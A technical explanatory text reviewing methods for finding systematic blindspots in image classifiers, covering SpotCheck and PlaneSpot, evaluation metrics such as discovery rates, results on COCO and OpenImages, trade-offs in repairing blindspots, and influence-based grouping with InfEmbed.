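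Now suppose that 15 of the missed dogs are overexposed and five are photographed in the dark. With a high enough penalty for mistakes, the SVM learns $h(x) = 1 - 2x$.

| Photographs | Number | Classifier | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 15 | Wrong | −1 |
| Ordinary light | 80 | Right | 1 |
| Very dark | 5 | Wrong | 3 |

The SVM correctly flags the overexposed dogs and has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. But it ranks the very dark dogs as the easiest images in the class, even though the classifier misclassifies all of them. A developer could catch this by checking for errors among the images with the highest decision values.

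Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so two blindspots will rarely lie in exactly opposite directions. If their directions differ but aren't opposite, one boundary can separate both from the successes. The list of hard images then mixes the two blindspots, and the best caption may describe only one or fit neither well.

Yenamandra and colleagues compared methods on classes with several blindspots using NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. They built training sets in which each of six classes usually appeared in one context, such as birds on grass. The other five contexts were that class's blindspots. The SVM method had a precision-at-10 of 0.19, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino and 0.56 to 0.62 for FACTS.

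The SVM method's score of 0.19 reflects the number of groups it returns more than their quality. It returns one list of ten hard images per class, and five blindspots share those ten places, so its average score cannot exceed 0.2. Nearly all the images it returned belonged to a blindspot, but this is not very impressive because five of the six contexts are blindspots.

Domino can return many groups but still did only slightly better, so allowing several groups is not enough. FACTS trains a classifier under a constraint that makes it rely heavily on the usual context, then clusters each class using that classifier's scores together with CLIP embeddings. Clustering on CLIP embeddings alone scored 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the full method in the same setting. But FACTS looks for blindspots with a deliberately simplified classifier, which may not fail on the same images as the one a developer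 plans to use.

LADDER partly solves this problem by testing several hypotheses separately, so it can confirm two blindspots in one class. However, the sentences that prompt the hypotheses still come from a single difference between averages. In the symmetrical dog example, both averages are 0, so the difference gives no guidance. In the uneven example, the errors average 0.5, so the difference points towards darkness, and the retrieved sentences would suggest that the classifier depends on dark photographs. The test would reject this hypothesis, because accuracy is 0% on the very dark photographs and 84% on the rest, but LADDER would still need a better one that the retrieved sentences don't supply. If the language model suggested "ordinary daylight", the test would confirm it and return a group that mixes dark and overexposed dogs.

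The approach suits blindspots that do not cancel each other out in the averages. Ghosh and colleagues also used UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. City cars in the countryside lack the urban background that the successes tend to have, and city cars next to a country object lack the urban object. Both attributes therefore contribute to the difference between the averages, and the language model can list them as separate hypotheses.

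## SpotCheck and PlaneSpot: a test with every blindspot known

Domino's benchmark cannot measure how often a method raises a false alarm on a trained classifier, because nobody knows all of that classifier's blindspots. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to solve this problem. A program draws squares, circles and other objects in images simple enough that it can list everything in them. The researchers plant one to three blindspots, then train a real network on the images. They first described SpotCheck in a workshop paper, *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), and published a fuller version the following year. They also introduced PlaneSpot, a discovery method that reduces the classifier's own features to two dimensions before clustering them.

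### How SpotCheck draws its images

The classifier's task is always to detect whether an image contains a square. The program can vary the following features.

| Part of the image | Feature | Usual value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Colour | White | Grey |
| Background | Texture | Plain | Speckled |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Presence | Absent | Present |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Size | Normal | Small |
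| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Colour | Blue | Orange |
| Square, rectangle, circle or text | Texture | Solid | Vertical stripes |
| Square | Number | One | Two |

In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary and the rest stay at their usual value. The number of varying features is the dataset's complexity. Every dataset has a background, squares and one to three of the other kinds of object, and the presence of each object always varies. To make an image, the program chooses between the two values of each varying feature with equal probability, then places the objects at random without overlap.

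A blindspot is defined by a list of five to seven feature values and contains every image that matches all of them. The number of values is the blindspot's specificity, and more specific blindspots are rarer. In one published example, the dataset has six varying features: the texture of the background, the presence, colour and texture of the square, and the presence and colour of the text. Each feature has two equally likely values, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. The blindspot "striped orange squares on a speckled background, with text" fixes five of the features, so it contains two of the 64 combinations, or about 3% of the images. If the text must also be orange, the specificity rises to six and the share halves.

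A list can also include whether the square lies above or below the middle of the image. This feature does not count towards complexity, because the program works it out from the finished layout instead of choosing it. A list that includes an object's colour, size or texture must also include the object's presence.

### Ambiguous sets of blindspots

When a network has several blindspots, there can be more than one correct way to divide up its mistakes. Suppose that only the colours of the square and the background vary, and that the network recognises blue squares on white but misses all other squares. Two descriptions fit this behaviour equally well:

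- It fails on orange squares, and on blue squares on grey.
- It fails on all squares on grey, and on orange squares on white.

A method that returns the second description gets no credit if the answer key contains the first. The group of orange squares on white lies entirely within the "orange squares" blindspot but covers only half of it. The group of squares on grey is split evenly between the two blindspots in the key, so it matches neither.

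This ambiguity arises when two blindspots form one connected region. SpotCheck prevents it by requiring any two blindspots in a set to differ in at least two features. Orange squares on grey and blue squares on white would be a valid pair, because both the square colour and the background colour differ.

The rule limits what SpotCheck can test. With only two varying features, no valid set of three blindspots exists. Larger sets need more varying features and longer lists, and each new blindspot has to resemble the earlier ones more closely. Plumb and colleagues chose their ranges so that every combination of complexity, specificity and number of blindspots was possible. As a result, all of SpotCheck's blindspots are narrow, typically covering about 3% of the images or less.

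### Training a network to fail

To plant the blindspots, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-18 on SpotCheck images. In the training and validation sets, they mislabel every image that belongs to a blindspot and label the rest correctly. The network might learn, for instance, not to classify striped orange squares on a speckled background as squares when the image contains text. The test images all have correct labels, so these predictions count as errors.

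Whether blindspots made this way resemble natural ones is an open question, but milder treatments did not work reliably. Plumb and colleagues tried them on 50 configurations, each consisting of a dataset, its blindspots and the network trained on it. When they mislabeled a random half of the images in each blindspot, the network learned all the intended blindspots in 36 configurations. When they mislabeled 30%, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, it did so in five.

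Leaving the blindspot's images out of training did not create the blindspot in any of the 50 cases, probably because the network had trained on enough striped squares, orange squares and speckled backgrounds to classify the missing combination correctly. Mislabelling all of those images created it every time. The test needs blindspots that the network has actually learned, because otherwise it would penalise methods for not finding blindspots that don't exist.

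### Precision, recall and the two discovery rates

Let $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$ be the true blindspots and $G_1, \dots, G_K$ the groups that a method returns. The blindspot precision of a group is the share of its images that lie in a given blindspot:

$$p_{km} = \frac{|G_k \cap \Psi_m|}{|G_k|}.$$

A group belongs to a blindspot if this share exceeds a threshold $\lambda_p$. Blindspot recall is the share of the blindspot's images that appear in any of the groups belonging to it. If $U_m$ is the set of all images in those groups, the recall is

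$$r_m = \frac{|U_m \cap \Psi_m|}{|\Psi_m|}.$$

The groups cover a blindspot if its recall exceeds a second threshold, $\lambda_r$. The discovery rate is the share of the true blindspots that the groups cover, and the false discovery rate is the share of the groups that belong to no blindspot:

$$DR = \frac{|\{m : r_m > \lambda_r\}|}{M}, \qquad FDR = \frac{|\{k : \max_m p_{km} \le \lambda_p\}|}{K}.$$

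The vertical bars around a set stand for the number of items in it. On SpotCheck, both thresholds are 0.8.

Suppose a network has two blindspots, A with 50 images and B with 40, and a method returns three groups that do not overlap.

| Group | Images | In A | In B | In neither | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

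Groups 1 and 2 both belong to A. Together they contain 44 of its 50 images, so A has a recall of 0.88 and the method has covered it. Group 3 contains three quarters of B, but half of the group's images come from outside B, so it does not belong to B. B therefore has a recall of 0. The discovery rate is 1/2, and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

The first two groups contain 54% and 34% of A, so neither would have covered it alone. Plumb and colleagues let groups combine because a person who sees "squares with blue circles" in one group and "squares with orange circles" in another can work out that the colour does not matter. Some of the methods they tested would have failed if groups could not be combined.

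"Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models" sets a high precision threshold because a person looking at a group of images would have trouble seeing the problem if the group were as mixed as GEORGE's clusters for CelebA.

The scoring heavily penalizes a group that merges two blindspots. Suppose the method returns one group of 80 images, 40 from A and 40 from B. Every image comes from a blindspot, but the group's precision is only 0.5 for each, too low for it to belong to either. The discovery rate is therefore 0, and the group counts as a false discovery.

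An uneven merger scores very differently. A group with 45 images from A and 10 from B has a precision of 0.82 for A and contains 90% of A's images. The discovery rate is then 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 0, although a developer could easily overlook the ten images from B.

The published false discovery rates also depend on the order of the groups. Plumb and colleagues allow each method up to ten groups, but this rate ignores any groups ranked below the last one that contributed to the discovery rate. Otherwise, a method would look worse simply because the researchers had asked for more groups than necessary. In the example with three groups, the false discovery rate would fall from 1/3 to 0 if group 3 came last. A user who looks through all ten groups may therefore see more false alarms than the rate suggests. The researchers also exclude a configuration from the average if the method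 found none of its blindspots.

### How PlaneSpot works

PlaneSpot has five steps:

1. Compute the classifier's own features for each image and reduce them to two numbers with scvis.
2. Rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add a third number, the classifier's confidence multiplied by a weight $w$.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to these three numbers.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

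In *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models*, Ding, Condon and Shah (2018) presented scvis, a tool for plotting measurements of gene activity in individual cells. They wanted the plots to show clusters and also which clusters lie near each other. As *A Comparison for Dimensionality Reduction Methods of Single-Cell RNA-seq Data* explains, scvis treats each cell's long list of measurements as generated from a point in a space with few dimensions, and a neural network learns how the two are related. It combines this with the objective of t-SNE, a popular plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

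The third number reflects the classifier's errors. Plumb and colleagues used $w = 0.025$, so an image gets 0.0245 if the classifier has 98% confidence in the correct class and 0.001 if it has 4%. A Gaussian cluster can be very thin in one direction, so the model can put these two images in different clusters even though their values are close together compared with the other coordinates, which run from 0 to 1. When the researchers tuned the method on 20 configurations, its discovery rate was 0.57 without the third number and 0.95 with it.

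PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

$$BIC = q \ln n - 2 \ln L.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $q$ the number of parameters in the model, and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. In three dimensions, a cluster free to take any Gaussian shape adds ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its covariance matrix and one for its weight. With 1,000 images, an extra cluster has to raise $\ln L$ by about 35 to lower the score.

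The ranking in the last step is equivalent to Barlow's. It multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of errors, so large clusters with a high error rate come first. A cluster of 40 images with 36 errors scores 0.9 × 36 = 32.4, a cluster of 400 images with 60 errors scores 0.15 × 60 = 9, and a cluster of three images, all misclassified, scores 1 × 3 = 3.

Plumb and colleagues ran variants of PlaneSpot on 50 separate configurations to check whether two dimensions are too few for features that began as 512 numbers.

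| Reduction | Dimensions | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 | 0.027 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 | 0.021 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 | 0.029 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 | 0.011 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.026 |

Two dimensions did as well as four and much better than 16, perhaps partly because of the penalty for extra clusters. With 16 dimensions plus the confidence, each cluster of free shape adds 171 parameters, so with 1,000 images it would have to raise $\ln L$ by about 590 to offset the penalty. This may lead to fewer, larger clusters that mix blindspots with other images. PCA did worse than the nonlinear methods with the same number of dimensions, presumably because the two directions with the most variation do not always separate the blindspots. Since scvis and t-SNE did equally well, Plumb and colleagues chose scvis for its speed on large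 datasets.

### Results on 100 configurations

For the main test, Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations and ran four methods on the test images that contain a square. They had already tuned one setting of each method on 20 other configurations. The table gives the averages, whose standard errors are 0.03 or 0.04 for the discovery rates and 0.01 for the false discovery rates.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
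|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

PlaneSpot's lead over Spotlight is about two standard errors, assuming the averages are independent, so it is probably real but not overwhelming. The workshop version of the study gave PlaneSpot a discovery rate of 0.85 and a false discovery rate of 0.03, with the same figures for the other methods.

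Every method has a low false discovery rate, partly because of the counting rules. Barlow's 0.03 is the least informative of the four because the average excludes configurations where a method found nothing. With a discovery rate of 0.43, Barlow must often have found nothing.

InfEmbed groups test images by which training images affected the classifier's predictions on them. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues reported a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15 for InfEmbed, compared with 0.85 and 0.07 for PlaneSpot. However, they ran InfEmbed on a reduced version of SpotCheck with only four varying features. Their discovery rates for the other four methods exactly match those in the 2022 workshop paper, so those rates seem to come from the original, more complex datasets. If so, the comparison does not show that InfEmbed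 would find more blindspots than PlaneSpot in the same images.

### What makes a blindspot hard to find

As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them on average, and false discovery rates rose. Scores on Domino's benchmark, where each classifier has only one planted blindspot, therefore probably overstate every method's performance. Plumb and colleagues add that fixing a single blindspot can make a network worse on others, so a developer who acts on an incomplete list may do harm.

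Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot also did worse on more specific blindspots, covering fewer of those defined by seven features than of those defined by five. Spotlight did not show this drop. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of blindspot size, because each added feature in SpotCheck halves the number of matching images.

Performance also depended on which features defined a blindspot. All the methods did worse when the definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. The researchers made similar comparisons for stripes and for the presence of a circle. In general, the features in the definition had less effect on PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own image representations, than on Barlow and Domino, which use another network's.

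The researchers tested how much the embedding contributed by giving Domino the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, matching Spotlight's, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Most of Domino's deficit therefore came from the embedding rather than its clustering. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP is less suited to drawings of shapes than to photographs like those in its training data.

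SpotCheck's method of planting blindspots probably also makes the classifier's own features more useful for finding them. To learn the wrong labels, the network has to recognise the exact combination of features that defines a blindspot, and its last layer has to separate the squares in that blindspot from all the others. CLIP's training didn't require it to learn that distinction.

PlaneSpot did badly when Yu and colleagues tested it on Domino's benchmark. Its precision-at-10 was the lowest of four methods on correlation blindspots (26.1%), rare blindspots (18.1%) and noisy labels (29.4%). However, they ran the methods on CLIP embeddings, so they did not test PlaneSpot as its designers intended it. In the same study, the group PlaneSpot returned for blond faces in CelebA had an accuracy of 68.4%, only eight points below the figure for all blond faces, while Domino's group had an accuracy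 of 34.6%. This version of PlaneSpot often failed to return groups with concentrated errors, let alone errors with a common theme.

### Settings that developers cannot tune

Every method has at least one setting the user must choose. Plumb and colleagues varied each method's main setting on the 20 tuning configurations.

| Method | Setting | Values tried | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate |
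|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 3 to 12 | 0.07 (depth 3) | 0.48 (depth 11 or 12) |
| Spotlight | Minimum total weight | 0.005 to 0.04 | 0.48 (0.04) | 0.88 (0.01 or 0.02) |
| Domino | Weight of labels and predictions, $\gamma$ | 5 to 20 | 0.48 ($\gamma = 5$) | 0.72 ($\gamma = 10$) |
| PlaneSpot | Weight of confidence, $w$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0.57 ($w = 0$) | 0.95 ($w = 0.025$) |

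For each method, the difference between a good and a bad setting was larger than the gap between PlaneSpot and Spotlight in the main test. PlaneSpot was fairly stable as long as it used the confidence at all, with discovery rates of 0.88 and 0.87 at the two higher weights. Spotlight's discovery rate fell by almost half when the minimum weight was twice or half the two best values.

Barlow found only 7% of the blindspots with the three levels its designers allowed. This is not surprising, because three conditions can hardly capture a combination of five to seven features. Barlow found more at depth 11, but a rule with up to 11 conditions lacks much of the readability that was the method's main attraction.

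A good average can also hide differences between blindspots. Spotlight had the same discovery rate at minimum weights of 0.01 and 0.02, but the two settings differed considerably in how well they found blindspots with five, six and seven features. The sizes of the blindspots may explain this if the minimum weight is a share of the images, as in the original Spotlight paper. A blindspot that requires a square and six other features contains about one in 64 of the images with squares, or 1.6%. A spotlight with a total weight of at least 2% has to include images outside the blindspot, while one of 1% can fit inside. A blindspot that requires a square and four other features contains about 6% of the images with squares, so the larger spotlight can cover more of it at once. A network with both kinds of blindspot may therefore have no single best setting.

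The researchers could choose these values only because they knew the true blindspots. Even so, all four methods scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower in the main test than with their best setting on the 20 tuning configurations. Those configurations may have been easier, or choosing the best of several scores may have inflated the tuning results. A developer with an ordinary classifier doesn't know its blindspots, and Plumb and colleagues describe tuning without that knowledge as an open problem.

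Later studies use indirect measures. Konforti and colleagues chose the number of groups for Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight by trying every number from 2 to 20 and keeping the one with the highest silhouette score. This method doesn't require known blindspots, but the silhouette score can be highest for the wrong clusters, as it was for GEORGE on CelebA.

Yu and colleagues tuned their own method by running it on half of the validation images and applying the result to the other half. They considered only settings whose groups had an accuracy at least 15 points below the overall figure, and picked the setting whose groups had the most closely connected images in the embedding. They still set the group size by experience, and on blond faces the accuracy of the returned group ranged from 19.2% to 67.7% depending on its size.

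### Merging as a cause of failure

Plumb and colleagues traced where the images in each missed blindspot ended up to find out why the methods had missed it. An image could end up in no group, in a group that belonged to its blindspot, in a merged group, or in an impure group. In a merged group, at least 80% of the images came from blindspots, but not enough came from any single one. In an impure group, too many images came from outside every blindspot. The table gives the average share of images with each outcome for the blindspots that each method failed to cover.

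| Method | In no group | In a correct group | In a merged group | In an impure group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

Merging accounted for at least a third of the images for every method. It was most common with PlaneSpot, although PlaneSpot missed the fewest blindspots overall. When PlaneSpot missed a blindspot, none of the blindspot's images were in a correct group. Spotlight often came closer. On average, 46% of the images in a blindspot it missed were in correct groups, but a blindspot counted as found only if more than 80% were.

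Spotlight was also the only method that left out a substantial share of the images. It searches for regions of high loss and can stop before reaching them all, whereas the other methods assign every image to a group. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues recommend that discovery methods divide up the whole dataset. They also doubt that decision trees like Barlow's, which split on one feature at a time, are a promising approach, because Barlow had a low discovery rate and produced many impure groups.

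In most of the ten configurations where merging was worst, the merging came from PlaneSpot's clustering rather than from the classifier. The classifier could in principle cause it, because it gives the same wrong answer on two blindspots of missed squares and so might not separate them in its last layer. To test this, the researchers looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional plots for those ten configurations, in which at least half of the images in the missed blindspots were in merged groups. In eight of the ten, they could easily see the true blindspots as separate areas, so the embedding had kept them apart.

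PlaneSpot's use of confidence as a third dimension may contribute to this merging. Images in two neighbouring blindspots all have low confidence, so a single cluster that is wide across the plane and thin along the confidence axis can fit both, and the penalty for extra clusters makes a split less likely. Plumb and colleagues suggest showing developers the plot and letting them draw the boundaries themselves. The researchers succeeded at this in eight of the ten cases, which is encouraging, but unlike a developer, they knew which blindspots they had planted.

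## Planted blindspots in real photographs

SpotCheck's drawings are so simple that its scores may be a poor guide to how discovery methods perform on photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories. These annotations let the researchers plant a blindspot such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" and identify the images that belong to it.

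### Planting blindspots in COCO

Each classifier was a ResNet-18 trained to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some blindspots consisted of a single category, such as zebras. Others also required a second object to be present or absent, as in "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". The researchers removed photographs that showed two categories of the same kind, such as a dog and a cat, so that blindspots could not overlap. As in SpotCheck, they mislabelled every training image in a blindspot and left the test labels correct.

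A network does not always learn a blindspot planted in photographs. Even if every training image of elephants with people is labelled "no animal", the network may still recognise the elephants in new images. Plumb and colleagues kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network's recall was at least 20 points lower inside each planted blindspot than outside.

Of the blindspots that networks learned, 54% were specific when the researchers had planted one per network, 47% when they had planted two and 40% when they had planted three. The failures to learn were therefore not random, and networks with more blindspots tended to have broader ones. If broad blindspots are easier to find, this tendency could hide any harm from having several at once.

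To remove this confounding, the researchers built a second pool of configurations in which they varied one factor and held the other fixed. To study the number of blindspots, they planted only single categories that a network had already learned as its sole blindspot. This gave 22 configurations with one blindspot, 30 with two and 30 with three. To study specificity, they planted one blindspot per network and compared the 22 single categories with 48 specific combinations. These comparisons are narrower, though, because the second pool contains no network with several specific blindspots.

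### Lower scores, similar trends

Because photographs are harder, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. A group now belonged to a blindspot if at least half of its images came from it, and those groups had to cover only half of the blindspot's images.

They also ran a smaller check on OpenImages, another large photograph collection. The task was to tell birds from other animals, and each blindspot was one kind of bird, such as chickens. The network learned all the planted blindspots in 48 of 49 configurations. They lowered the recall threshold further, to 0.3. The table gives the discovery rates from the first COCO pool and from OpenImages, next to the SpotCheck results.

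| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On COCO, even the best method missed more than half of the planted blindspots on average, despite the easier criteria. The lower precision threshold also reduces the penalty for merging. For example, a group with 35 zebras and 25 elephants counts towards the zebra blindspot, although someone looking through it might conclude that the classifier performs poorly on African wildlife in general.

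PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are independent, so it could be due to chance. On OpenImages the top three methods are too close to rank, and only Barlow is clearly behind. Reducing the features to two dimensions still worked on photographs, but the result depended on the reduction method. PlaneSpot's discovery rate on COCO was the same with t-SNE as with scvis, but only 0.33 with PCA.

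Plumb and colleagues could not measure false discovery rates on photographs, because these networks probably also have natural blindspots, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Two trends from SpotCheck also appeared in the second COCO pool. The methods generally found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had more of them, and all four did worse on specific blindspots than on single categories. COCO's annotations do not cover features such as an object's texture, so the researchers could not repeat every SpotCheck comparison.

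Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had one broad blindspot and worse when it had several blindspots. The two did about equally well when it had a single specific one. A benchmark with only one blindspot per classifier could therefore favour Domino. The first COCO pool is skewed towards broad blindspots, because the networks more often failed to learn specific ones.

The true blindspots are also less certain than in SpotCheck. A network might have low recall on "elephants with people" only because it misses elephants with riders, a narrower group that the annotations don't identify. A method that returned only images of elephants with riders would have correctly identified the failure, but could fail the test because those images cover too little of the planted blindspot.

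### Which embedding works better

The Domino and SpotCheck studies give conflicting evidence about how well the classifier's own features work for finding blindspots. In the Domino study's comparison of embeddings, these features did much worse than CLIP on photographs and were the worst choice for rare and noisy-label blindspots on X-rays. In SpotCheck, however, the methods that used them handled different types of blindspot better. The evidence from COCO seemed to favor CLIP again, as Domino, which uses CLIP, overtook Spotlight, which does not.

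Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP being better suited to photographs than to drawings. Their main evidence is that Domino did better on SpotCheck when they replaced CLIP with the classifier's own features. This shows that CLIP hurt Domino's performance on drawings, but they did not repeat the swap on COCO, so they have not shown that CLIP helped on photographs.

The embedding also cannot fully explain Spotlight's poor result on COCO, because PlaneSpot used the same features and found 48% of the blindspots, while Spotlight found 14%. Part of the cause must be how Spotlight searches those features, or its settings, which Plumb and colleagues acknowledge were probably not the best for these networks. Spotlight's groups may have been too small. A whole category such as dogs can make up a much larger share of the images than SpotCheck's narrow blindspots do, so ten small groups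 might not cover half of it. Spotlight did much better on OpenImages, where covering 30% was enough, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The conflict with Eyuboglu and colleagues' results may come from how each group created its blindspots. Mislabelling a whole blindspot teaches the network to recognise it, much as a misleading correlation teaches it to recognise the correlated attribute. Training puts much less pressure on the network to represent a subclass separately when the subclass is rare or has only a few wrong labels scattered through it.

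Pretraining may also matter. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained classifiers from random weights, whereas Plumb and colleagues started from pretrained networks for SpotCheck and OpenImages. A pretrained network already has features for many concepts that its new task does not require. No experiment has separated the effect of pretraining from that of the planting method, so PlaneSpot's success on COCO is weak evidence that a classifier's own features would reveal a concept the classifier never learned.

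### Do planted blindspots resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues chose to mislabel every image in a blindspot because gentler ways of creating one often failed on SpotCheck. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it probably makes the blindspots unusually severe. SpotCheck's networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, whereas the ImageNet classifier that had trouble with purses without visible buckles still recognised 58% of the purses in Barlow's high-error group. A discovery method has a weaker signal when errors are mixed with so many successes.

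Wrong labels also cause few of the documented blindspots. Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 examples from earlier research and attribute seven to misleading correlations, five to rarity and one to noisy labels. The list is not a random sample, and researchers may overlook label errors more easily than other causes. Still, a benchmark that relies entirely on mislabelling tests a kind of blindspot that researchers rarely report.

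Domino's benchmark covers all three causes. Its noisy-label settings use error rates of 1% to 30%, which rarely produced the intended blindspots in SpotCheck. Label noise may produce blindspots more easily in photographs than in drawings, and Eyuboglu and colleagues kept only settings with an accuracy gap of at least 10 points. However, they describe the label noise as a property of the whole dataset. If it extends to the test images, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail on up to 30% of the subclass. A discovery method could then score well by finding wrong labels instead of a weakness in the classifier.

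Leaving a blindspot's images out of training did not work as a way to plant it on SpotCheck, but this may be true only of drawings. Rarity does cause failures in photographs, since 177 rare settings in Domino's benchmark met the 10-point requirement. Benchmark designers can therefore plant blindspots in photographs by making a subclass rare, although the networks will not learn all of them.

To see what natural blindspots look like, Plumb and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the features of classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Many blindspots reported in earlier work were visible, but they often had irregular shapes. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster. For baseball gloves, confidence fell gradually towards a region of images taken outside baseball fields, and it was also low for the surrounding images, almost all of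 which were taken on baseball fields. Natural blindspots may therefore fade into their surroundings, unlike planted ones, which have exact boundaries because the researchers decide which images to mislabel.

The plots also led Plumb and colleagues to question published work suggesting that a classifier relied on human hands to recognise tench, a fish that anglers are often holding in ImageNet photographs. The plot suggested that the classifier instead struggled with underwater photographs, so they collected new images from the web. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. This suggests that the absence of people was not the main problem, but five errors are too few to firmly establish the underwater blindspot.

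These doubts also apply to later comparisons, since Yu and colleagues reused Domino's benchmark. The alternative is to study natural blindspots, without a list of the true blindspots to check results against. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a method based on image attributes, notes that the field has no standard evaluation process and that people may describe the same group of images very differently.

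### Repairing one blindspot can worsen another

Plumb and colleagues base their warning about repairing a single blindspot on two earlier studies. One, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars. In its training images, the background and the nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

The researchers retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group, using labels for the background but not the object. For cars where only the background was unusual, the shortfall from overall accuracy shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2. For cars where only the object was unusual, it grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. Retraining with labels for the object but not the background cut the object shortfall from 11.0 points to 0.5 but raised the background shortfall from 15.4 to 31.4. Retraining with both sets of labels reduced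 both shortfalls.

The other study, *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022), found that testing repair methods on a dataset with two biases exposed problems that tests with a single bias had missed.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the evidence from the object itself and $s_j$ the strength of misleading cue $j$. For a group of images, the classifier's margin is

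$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{cues that agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{cues that disagree}} s_j,$$

where a cue agrees if it points to the correct class. The classifier is right when $M$ is positive, and a repair removes one cue from the sum. Suppose the car itself has strength 1, the background 2 and the nearby object 2.5. For a city car on a city street next to a cow, the margin is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Once a repair removes the background cue, the margin is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and it is wrong. The city street had been compensating for the cow.

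In this model, a repair never lowers accuracy on the worst group, because all the remaining cues are misleading there and removing any of them can only help. Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Removing the classifier's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background repair, to 85.8% after the watermark repair and to 98.2% after both. A developer who tracks only the worst group would therefore miss the loss of accuracy on other groups.

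A repair can also do harm when there is no misleading cue. *HiBug2* fine-tuned a classifier on 20 extra photographs of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on such images and slightly on groups that shared one of those attributes. But it fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated groups, probably because the network overfit the 20 photographs.

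## InfEmbed and manifold compactness: measuring coherence without known answers

Without a list of the true blindspots, a developer can still measure whether accuracy on a returned group is low, but needs a computable definition of coherence to measure whether its images belong together. Wang and colleagues built InfEmbed to group errors influenced by the same training images. Yu and colleagues call a group coherent when its images are close together along the curved surface on which the data lie. The two definitions can produce different groups because a classifier can misclassify similar-looking images for different reasons.

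### Wrong for the same reason

Wang and colleagues give the example of a hip-fracture detector deployed at a new hospital. It may fail on some X-rays because it relied on the signature of the first hospital's scanner, and on others because its training data lacked that kind of patient. A good method should return these two kinds of failure as separate groups.

To make "reason" computable, they use influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how much one training example affected one prediction. The direct way to find out would be to remove a training image, train the classifier again and see how its loss on the test image changed. Repeating this for every training image is impractical. An influence function estimates the result from the trained network alone:

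$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $z'$ is a training image, $z$ is a test image, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the loss on an image responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters. Influence is positive if removing $z'$ would raise the loss on $z$, meaning the training image helped, and negative if the training image did harm.

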